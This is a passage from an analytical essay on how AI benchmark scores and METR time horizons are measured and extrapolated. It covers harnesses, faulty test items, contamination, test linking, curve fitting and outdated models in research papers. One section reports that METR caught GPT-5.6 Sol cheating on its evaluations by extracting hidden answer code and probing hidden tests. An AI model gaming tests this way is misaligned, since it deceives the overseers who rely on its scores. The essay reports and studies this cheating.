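The scoring rule also changed. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation replaced the second-best human player with the median player as its baseline and raised the cap on each level from 100% to 115%. It estimates the net effect at about half a percentage point, which is trivial compared with 62.7% but as large as the entire launch score. It is therefore safer to describe the change over the period as a gain of 62 points than as a 125-fold improvement, because a small rule change could double or halve the launch score on which the ratio is based.

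### Identical conditions can still be unfair

The same test harness can help one model more than another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game afresh every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI had trained Sol to rely on its earlier reasoning and sold it with reasoning retention switched on. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

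OpenAI was reporting on its own model and had an obvious interest in a higher number. But the finding is plausible, and it isn't limited to OpenAI's models. TNW reports that an Nvidia harness took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

ARC Prize has a good argument for its minimal interface. People who walk into its testing centre solve the games without tools or coaching, and a harness can contain problem-solving done by the people who built it. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. These results show that the model could read the games and enter moves, but that the gains from the harness didn't transfer.

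Which harness is right depends on the question. A company deciding whether to use a model wants the score with the features it would buy. Someone tracking progress wants the same conditions at each date, and for ARC-AGI-3 only the minimal interface has scores going back to March. If newer models depend more on retained reasoning than older ones did, a harness that discards it will lower their scores more, and even that trend will understate progress. The best protection is to test a few old models in the new harness too. Without those results, nobody can tell how much of the difference between 0.50% and 99.9% comes from the models rather than the harness.

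### Changed tasks and faulty answers

Scores from different dates are harder to compare when a benchmark's questions change, as they did in FrontierMath, a set of unpublished research-level problems from Epoch AI. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, according to a September 2026 report by QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet. Astra scored 97.6%, according to the same report, which OpenAI rounds to 98%. But in June 2026, Epoch AI issued a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

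A rough calculation shows how much the correction could matter. Suppose Tier 4 had the average share of errors, so that about 21 of its 50 problems were faulty. The 2025 models got two or three answers right. If no model could get credit on a faulty problem, they solved two or three of the 29 sound ones, which is 7% to 10% instead of 5%. If they instead solved all 21 faulty problems correctly and lost the marks to bad answer keys, their score should have been about 47%. Nobody has suggested anything close to that. Even in that case, at least half of the rise is real, and very probably nearly all of it is.

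Faulty items distort scores more near the top of a scale. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models failed most often. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit the problems most likely to be broken, but it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that wrote a valid fix every time might therefore score only around 84%, and progress would appear to level off there. Repairing the tests would then raise the score without any improvement in the model.

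Composite scores also have versions. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Within days Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in the index, and its announcement of version 4.3 on 7 September put both models at 53. Astra's lower score and the loss of Fable 5.1's lead came from the change in tests, not from changes to either model.

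### Scoring and analysis

Two evaluators can watch the same attempts and reach very different results. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had run in its standard harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another it slipped code into its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

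| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The range from 11.3 to 270 hours is a factor of 24, or 4.6 doublings. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart. At that rate, the choice of rule changes the result by the equivalent of about 18 months of progress. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that determine where a strong model's limit is, which explains the absurd upper bound.

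Only the 11.3-hour figure follows the rule METR applied to earlier models, but METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Applying the same rule to every model can still bias their scores by different amounts. When METR counts a cheating attempt as a failure, it in effect assumes that the model would not have solved the task honestly, and this assumption affects the score more when a model cheats more often. METR concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, based partly on benchmark results that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend. That may well be right, but because the conclusion relies on the trend, it can't serve as new evidence for it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

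Errors in the analysis can change the slope of a whole trend. In March 2026, METR corrected one such error, a penalty in its software that made every fitted success curve slightly too flat. METR explains that this tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, so progress looked faster than it was. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%. METR's tracker lists it in a dated log, so readers can tell that a horizon copied in February and one copied in April come from different calculations.

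Not every publisher keeps such a log. Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found five altered figures, according to TNW. The hallucination rate listed for Astra went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score that OpenAI listed for Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. A benchmarking specialist told Fortune that figures routinely shift around a launch and proposed that companies explain each revision. Until they do, a score in a spreadsheet needs both the date it was copied and the date of the test.

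### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data, so that the score partly measures memorization. This tends to exaggerate progress, because an old test's questions are more likely to be in newer models' training data. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems.

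Keeping test questions private prevents the simplest kind of contamination, but not every kind. ARC-AGI-3's two predecessors used coloured grids, which the data files store as numbers. While verifying Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta. This is correct, but the prompt neither gave the colour code nor named the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the solutions, until hardly any private puzzle is unfamiliar. The colour code is good evidence that Gemini 3 was trained on material in this format. It doesn't show whether anyone deliberately trained it on similar puzzles, or how much the familiarity raised its score.

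ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on public and private games. The comparison works only if one knows what gap to expect from a model that has seen neither, and the organisation's documents conflict on this. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, while the testing policy describes them as harder, with higher scores expected on the semi-private set. Sol's scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard fit the paper's description. That gap might look suspicious to an evaluator who relied on the policy, but not to one who relied on the paper.

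A large gap can have causes other than memorisation. Opus 4.6's horizon dropped 40% on private tasks, but Anthropic denied memorisation, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model remembered the published problems. The model was also unusually good at similar problems elsewhere.

### Linking an old test to a new one

When a benchmark changes, researchers can connect the versions by linking, which means placing scores from both on a common scale by means of systems that took both. Costa uses the equation

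*g*(new score) = *α* + *β* × *g*(old score) + *ε*,

where *g* is a chosen transformation, such as a logarithm. If the slope *β* is 1, the new test shifts every score by the same amount on that scale. For time horizons on a logarithmic scale, a shift might make every horizon 10% longer, which would leave the doubling time alone. If *β* is not 1, the new test stretches or compresses the differences between models, and the measured rate of progress changes with it.

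METR's own tasks provide the first test. METR (2026) introduced a second version of its suite in January, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53. Some horizons in minutes, before and after, were:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

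On the new suite, the weakest models' horizons got shorter and the stronger models' got longer. Opus 4.5's horizon was 34 times GPT-4's on the old suite and 89 times on the new. For the seven systems with both measurements, Costa finds a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), which means each doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A doubling time of seven months would therefore become 5.8 months with no change in any model. A simple regression on the seven pairs in METR's January table gives a steeper slope of 1.26, perhaps because Costa froze his data in August, after METR had corrected its curves.

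METR's chart of the whole period since 2019 combines results from different versions of its task suite without putting them on a common scale. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which would have required substantial changes to the harness, so it kept their old values and added the new results after them. Nobody has checked whether the stretch also applies to those early models. If it does, their horizons on the new suite would be shorter and the long-run trend somewhat steeper.

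Costa's second test compares the multiple-choice exam MMLU with a harder successor called MMLU-Pro. For six common systems the slope depends heavily on the transformation:

| Scale | Slope |
|---|---|
| Logit (log-odds) | 0.976 |
| Probit (similar, based on the normal curve) | 1.043 |
| Percentage points | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.984 |

Suppose, for example, that the harder test lowers every model's log-odds by 1.5. A model that improves from 80% to 90% on the easy test will improve from 47% to 67% on the hard one. The two gains are equal in log-odds, but the second is twice as large in percentage points. An analyst who plots raw percentages would conclude that progress had sped up when the test changed. Log-odds suit scores with a floor and a ceiling better, but that alone doesn't make them the correct scale. MMLU-Pro also differs from MMLU in its questions, its answer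 options and the amount of reasoning it demands. Costa uses the comparison as a stress test, not as a way to convert scores between the two.

With only six or seven common systems, linking can detect only large distortions. The interval around METR's slope extends about 0.185 in each direction, so an estimate must be at least that far from 1 to rule out a simple shift. If the true slope were 1.10, most studies would produce estimates below 1.185 and miss the distortion. Costa calculates that the true slope must differ from 1 by about 0.25 for such a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting a 10% distortion, he would need about 31 common systems for METR's suites and 23 for the MMLU pair, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. The MMLU estimate of 0.976 is therefore weak evidence that there is no distortion, since its interval runs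 from 0.793 to 1.159.

The slope estimate would be more precise with more systems, and with very weak and very strong models rather than a cluster in the middle. Costa's method also treats the old scores as exact. Random error in those scores usually makes a slope look flatter than it is, so the real stretch in METR's scale may be somewhat larger than 1.206. Ho and colleagues link far more systems for the ECI, which reduces random error, but many of their scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models, and adding data doesn't correct for that.

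### One model, two horizons

In December 2025, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes. On 29 January 2026, it published a figure of 320 minutes for the same model because it had changed how it measured horizons. The doubling-time formula would convert this 11% increase over 41 days into a doubling time of about nine months, even though the model had not improved.

The change can be split into two steps using METR's intermediate results, because METR had also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the old tasks, the new software gave 270 minutes, 7% less than before. Adding the new tasks then gave 320 minutes, 19% more. Both steps include random variation between runs, so the split is approximate. The move to Inspect affected some models much more on the old tasks. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2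 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164.

In practice, the danger is in comparing two models using results from different suites. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new. Someone who took GPT-5's 138 minutes from an old article and Opus 4.5's 320 from a recent one would get 2.3, which is higher than the ratio on either suite. METR's tracker keeps the two suites as separate series for this reason. Similarly, a horizon measured on the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 can't simply extend a line drawn through results from the earlier tasks.

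### How little of the record overlaps

Linking requires systems that appear in both sets of results, and Costa's audit found few of them. He assembled 62 models released up to August 2026, intending to forecast capability from training computation. He had computation estimates for 43 models and METR horizons for 26, but both for only seven. Estimates are missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, including every one from 2026, because companies have stopped disclosing the information. All 35 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have computation estimates, but none has a horizon in his data. A curve relating computation to time horizon could therefore be fitted to only seven models, all closed and released before 2026.

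Costa's evidence is also concentrated, with 52 of his 71 quantitative results coming from METR's programme. He measures this with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares of all sources. The index is 0.542, so the record is about as diverse as one with 1/0.542, or 1.85, equally represented sources. Even that may overstate its diversity, because the 52 results appear to be the 50% and 80% horizons of 26 models, and METR reads both of a model's horizons off the same fitted curve. A mistake in METR's human timings could affect all 52 results.

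The audit is a preprint by a single author, and these proportions describe his selection, not the whole field. He chose models partly because they had the data his forecast needed, which would favour METR. He also counted horizons only from the new suite. METR estimated horizons for several open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, according to its log. The lack of any overlap among open-weight models is therefore partly due to the version change, and retesting those models on the current suite would fill some of the gap.

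Open-weight models are particularly useful for this because their developers can't withdraw them. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Costa recommends that evaluators keep a fixed panel of open-weight models and rerun it whenever a test, harness or scoring rule changes. If the panel's scores shift, the measuring method has changed, and the size of the shift is a first estimate of how much to correct every other score.

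## Estimating the pace of progress from the data

Two analysts can start from the same results and report growth rates that differ by a factor of two because they included different models, began at different dates or fitted different curves. Epoch AI handled these choices well in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by trying several sets of models and several curves, then judging each curve by how well it predicted results held back from the fitting.

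### Which models to include

Most trend lines include only models that scored higher than every earlier release, which keeps small, cheap models from lowering the line. But a record score can be partly luck, because a model that happened to do well in testing is more likely to set a record. Frequent releases can also look like fast progress, since a company that divides one large improvement among five models adds five data points to the chart instead of one.

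Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways. One version contained the models that set a record score, and another contained the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two were daily series. One kept the best score constant until a model beat it, and the other followed a straight line from each record to the next. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

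Public releases may not be enough to estimate the pace of progress, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for three unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the rate otherwise unchanged. Scores for the unreleased models continued the steep climb, which makes that explanation hard to maintain.

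OpenAI's internal version of the ECI shows a much smaller change. By that measure, frontier progress has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian-language report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 17% higher than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures cover different models and periods, so both may be right.

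Someone forecasting next year's products has good reason to include internal models, but mixing different kinds of dates can distort the trend. Companies often finish a model months before they release it, so a chart that plots public models by release date and internal models by completion date will bend upwards at the end even if progress has not sped up.

### Where the window starts

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the doubling time of METR's horizons at about seven months since 2019, or 207 days. METR's January 2026 revision gave 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. To see how much the choice matters, take Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 and project it forward with

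later horizon = starting horizon × 2^(days elapsed / doubling time).

At 131 days, a year contains 2.79 doublings, which multiply the horizon by 6.9.

| Window starts | Doubling time | Projected horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 207 days | 18 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

The three projections eventually range from a little over two working days to more than two working weeks. After six months, however, the highest is only 2.2 times the lowest, a gap about as large as the usual error in one of METR's horizon estimates.

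A long window averages recent progress with progress from a period when companies built models differently, but a short one includes few models, so a single jump can look like a faster rate. Suppose horizons double every four months for two years, and a new training method adds one extra doubling all at once. There are then seven doublings instead of six, and the formula gives a doubling time of 3.4 months, even though the doubling time was four months both before and after the jump. Epoch AI found both a jump and a faster trend in the models that began to appear in late 2024, so the 89-day figure probably reflects both.

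The end of the window matters too. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits one line to data from 2019 onward and another to data from 2023 onward. It omits every model whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours, the limit of METR's reliable range. This precaution is reasonable, but it flattens the line when progress is fast, because a new model enters the fit only if its measured horizon is 16 hours or less. A better approach is to keep those models and record their horizons as "at least 16 hours". Statisticians call such data censored and have standard methods for analyzing it.

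### What later measurements can settle

The three projections can be compared with the models that followed Opus 4.5:

| Model | At 207 days | At 131 days | At 89 days | Measured 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 7 hours | 8 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 11 hours | 17 hours | 28 hours | 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) |
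| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 14 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | About a working week, on newer tasks |

Opus 4.6 is above all three lines, but its interval includes all of them. Sol's result is almost exactly on the slowest line under METR's standard rule for cheating, but the 71 hours METR got by discarding the cheating attempts would be far above the fastest line.

All three projections for November 2026 are above the 16-hour limit of METR's 228-task suite. Only 31 of its tasks last eight hours or more, and a statistician who works with METR has estimated that people had completed only about five of the 30 longest. A model that succeeds at most of these tasks might have a horizon of 18 hours or 92 hours.

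The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 were meant to help with this. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks of about a working week and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, or 110 days. If a week is 40 hours, the rise from 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 40 hours for Astra implies a doubling time of 97 days, but this is only a rough check because the two measurements come from different task suites. If the 40 hours could be wrong by a factor of two either way, Astra's true horizon is between 20 and 80 hours. That range includes the projections from doubling times of 131 and 89 days, but not the 14 hours projected from 207 days. The new results are therefore good evidence against simply extending the 2019 trend, but they don't help much in choosing between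 131 and 89 days.

### Testing curves on results they haven't seen

Adding parameters can always make a curve match past data more closely, so a close match is weak evidence that the curve will predict future data. Epoch AI instead tested eight curves by using them to forecast. In the table, "the index" means any of the measures Epoch AI used.

| Curve | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Straight line | The index gains the same amount each year |
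| Two separate lines | Reasoning and non-reasoning models follow different trends |
| Line with at most one bend | The rate may change once, on a date the fit chooses |
| Line with a logarithmic term | The rate rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | The rate rises steadily |
| Power law | The gain grows as a power of elapsed time |
| Exponential | The rate rises by a constant factor each year |
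| Hyperbolic | The index becomes infinite on a particular date |

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024.

The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and two indexes that Epoch AI built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, which tests models on writing machine-learning code for unusual problems. Because METR's horizon is measured in logarithms, a straight line means that the horizon in hours grows exponentially, and an exponential curve means that its doubling time keeps shrinking.

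Epoch AI tested the curves with expanding-window cross-validation. For METR's horizons, it first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and used it to predict later ones. It then added the next model to the data, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this until the data ran out. For the other measures, the first cutoff fell between June 2024 and January 2025, when each had enough data points.

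Epoch AI scored the predictions by their root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so misses of 1 and 7 points give an error of 5 rather than their plain average of 4. Before seeing the results, Epoch AI made the error across the following six months its main criterion. Predicting only the next model would barely test a forecast, and a longer period would have left too few cases.

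Epoch AI also checked whether the winning curve ranked first only because of one or two models. It removed observations one at a time, or in blocks of 10% for the daily series, and recalculated the ranking. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials among the best performers. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

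Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023. Two separate lines predicted best across those three, with reasoning models starting above the earlier trend and improving two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But on each individual measure, several other accelerating curves did about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

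Holding back data doesn't remove every advantage of hindsight. Epoch AI chose its candidates in 2026, after reasoning models were known to have been a turning point. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw a second line. It is also unclear how much of the change came from reasoning itself, because in the same months companies began using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success.

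On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such restricted conditions, so progress there may never have sped up. But it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

The three accelerating measures mainly cover programming and mathematics, which are natural targets for reinforcement learning because software can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on work that is harder to check. Later evidence supports this caution. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines OpenAI's data on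 its own research work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied, although four months is a short window.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) seems at first to contradict Epoch AI. Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's task results and found that they matched the data equally well. Under steady exponential growth, with a doubling time of 4.3 months, the 50% horizon reaches one month around September 2028. A quadratic curve reaches that point around November 2027, and a curve with a ceiling almost never does.

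The two findings are compatible. Moss's main analysis covers only models that METR tested on its January 2026 suite, and the change of pace happened near the beginning of that series. A single acceleration in 2024 followed by a constant doubling time would produce both results. When METR's Thomas Kwa pointed out that data going back to 2019 might favour some curves over others, Moss refitted the curves to all the models. They still fit about equally well, although none fit the change of pace well.

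### The case for a levelling curve

None of Epoch AI's eight curves has a ceiling, so its study cannot show whether progress is about to level off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data support levelling off about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to 15 record-setting models released up to November 2025. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

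The sigmoid fitted the horizons with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. Measuring errors in minutes favours the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of minutes. Predicting 8 minutes for a 4-minute horizon adds 16 to the sum of squares, but a 10% error on a 160-minute horizon adds 256, so the last few models determine most of the score. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curve only on the data used to fit it. They present levelling off as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast.

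Newer models contradicted the simple sigmoid within months. A sigmoid of this kind is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. This one's inflection point was in June 2025, when the curve was still below the 138 minutes METR measured for GPT-5, released that August, so its ceiling must be below about five hours. Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the sigmoid's data, and METR measured it at 4 hours 49 minutes on the old suite. That result alone would prove little, because its interval is wide. But Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, or about 7 without the published tasks, and Sol reached 11.3 hours even with its cheating attempts counted as failures.

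Ge and colleagues also propose a model with two parts:

horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning),

where *base* is the capability of the underlying language model, *reasoning* is the contribution of reasoning training, and each follows its own sigmoid. The two *γ*s are scale factors. Because the parts multiply, the second can take over as the first levels off, so the total keeps climbing. Ge and colleagues put the inflection of the base at November 2024 and that of reasoning at June 2026. Unless another breakthrough arrives, the horizon then flattens.

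This version was harder to test because its projections stayed close to METR's seven-month exponential until July 2026. That exponential has turned out too low. Starting from GPT-5's 138 minutes, it reaches only about seven hours by July 2026, and Opus 4.6 had already passed that in February. So the published projections were wrong here too, although the idea behind them may still be correct. A run of breakthroughs can look like a smooth exponential, and the growth will end if the breakthroughs stop. But anyone can explain any new gain by adding another sigmoid, so the idea can be tested only if someone predicts when the next slowdown will come.

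### Why early data cannot show a ceiling

The difficulty in recognising an S-curve early is mathematical. Let *E* be a growing exponential and *K* the ceiling. The corresponding sigmoid is

*y* = *K* × *E* / (*K* + *E*).

Dividing both sides by *E* and rearranging gives

*y* / *E* = 1 − *y* / *K*.

The sigmoid is therefore 1% below the exponential when it has reached 1% of its ceiling, and 10% below when it has reached 10%. In this invented example, the exponential starts at one hour and doubles every four months, and the sigmoid has a ceiling of 64 hours:

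| Month | 0 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (hours) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 256 |
| Sigmoid (hours) | 0.98 | 3.8 | 12.8 | 21.3 | 32 | 51 |

At month 16 the curves differ by a fifth, which is far too little to detect when measurements may be wrong by a factor of two. The difference reaches a factor of two only at month 24, when the sigmoid is already halfway to its ceiling. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 640 hours would be at 15.6 hours in month 16, so early measurements can't determine the height of the ceiling either. Testing more models would average out some of the random error, but not the errors they share from taking the same test.

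A good exponential fit is evidence only that any ceiling is well above the current level, not that there is no ceiling. Likewise, a good sigmoid fit is not evidence that the sigmoid's ceiling is real.

### How few tasks lie in the range that matters

Critics of METR's chart object that its recent part depends on very few tasks. According to Witkin, 66 of the 170 tasks in the original suite take people between one and 30 seconds, and most of the rest are software problems that take between a minute and 30 hours. Only 14 tasks take between one and four hours, while the best models' horizons grew from about one hour to more than four during 2025.

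If a model's true success rate in that range is 50%, the standard error from 14 independent tasks is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 14), or 13 percentage points, so a 95% interval would run from roughly 24% to 76%. Repeating the same tasks adds little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. METR had also published descriptions of many of the tasks, so a developer could have trained a model on similar ones, perhaps without intending to improve its horizon.

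This is a serious objection to conclusions about which model led in 2025 or whether the doubling time changed that autumn, but it matters less for the longer trend. METR fits each model's success curve to all the tasks, not just those near its horizon, and the record since 2019 spans many doublings outside the range from one to four hours. Nguyen and Fithian also note that METR doesn't use release dates when it estimates horizons. METR therefore observed the exponential pattern over time rather than assuming it. Its January 2026 revision more than doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more, which narrowed the intervals for the strongest models.

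### Why a trend needs an account of its causes

If past data can't determine which curve is right, the choice depends on what has been producing the growth and whether it can continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, attribute it to compute, the computing power that companies use for training and experiments. In their model, a system's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also require compute. After a short adjustment period, this gives

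growth of horizon = *e* × (1 + *s*) × growth of compute.

Here *e* is the percentage rise in the horizon when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same, and *s* is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% growth in experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *e* at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for *s*, so the product *e*(1 + *s*) is about 0.89. With those values, ten times as much compute makes the horizon nearly eight times as long. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon, and a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

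Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but not much in training method. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose nearly linearly with compute, with a similar slope in both families (R² = 0.91), though the line flattened slightly for the largest models. They inferred most of these horizons from other benchmarks and do not regard the check as decisive.

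If OpenAI's own spending projections hold, compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. The 50% horizon would then reach one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon would reach it seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer for the 80% horizon because it is further behind, so more of its growth happens after the slowdown. If additional compute also brings diminishing returns, the 50% horizon would reach one week seven years later than the simple trend implies, instead of two.

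These dates depend on a starting rate that now looks too slow. If Astra's horizon was about 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month of 167 hours in spring 2027, well before the projected slowdown. The model also assumes that horizons grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, which Epoch AI's study contradicts.

In their model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not researchers' labour, limits the search for better algorithms, which rules out AI systems speeding up their own development without more compute. They calculate that including human staff changes little. But The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI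 in its research. If so, the model omits what has recently become a major cause of progress.

Compute could still limit that progress later, since AI researchers also need it to run their experiments. METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but it also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well supported that conclusion is.

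## Anchoring on early failures

Estimating a rate of progress requires recent results, but many people learn what AI can do from published studies or news stories about them. By the time they read about a study, the models it tested are usually out of date.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far out of date they are. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. They found 18,574 that tested named language models on work in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. For each paper they calculated

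gap = ECI of the best model available to the public at the time of the test − ECI of the best model tested.

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year, so the typical researcher was using a model about ten months behind the best. The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45), because researchers were moving to newer models only about two-thirds as fast as the frontier advanced.

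The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, and most papers don't give a date. Among papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse, only 18.4% did. For the rest they assumed that the test happened 180 days before publication, then tried other assumptions:

| Time from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 |
| 180 days (main assumption) | 10.45 |
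| 365 days | 3.83 |
| Known, because the paper states the test date (746 papers) | 3.52 |

The 3.52 is the most trustworthy figure for how far behind the researchers were when they ran their tests, and it is only a little over three months of progress. It may not apply to other researchers, because those who record their test dates may also be more careful about which model they use. Alternatively, most tests may happen closer to a year before publication than six months, which would bring the other papers' gap down to a similar level. But readers see a result only when it is published, or later. The 14.84 in the top row is calculated as if almost every test took place on publication day, so it is the best guide to how outdated a new paper is for its readers. At 12.5 points a year, that is about 14 months.

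A reader could allow for the delay if reports of the result named the model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested, and the odds of this rose by 23% a year. In an invented but realistic example they give, researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with a single prompt and no tools or web search. Their abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at it. A doctor who reads the newspaper cannot tell that the finding concerns one small model. Gringras and Salahshoor did not trace any real citations, so nobody knows how often this happens.

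They also warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They did not rerun any of the tests, and a newer model might fail the same tasks. They also did not find larger gaps in papers with negative conclusions than in papers with positive ones (the difference was −0.29 points, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.20). Outdated models are therefore a problem across the whole literature, and there is no evidence that they are a particular source of claims that AI can't do something.

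### The lag in medical research

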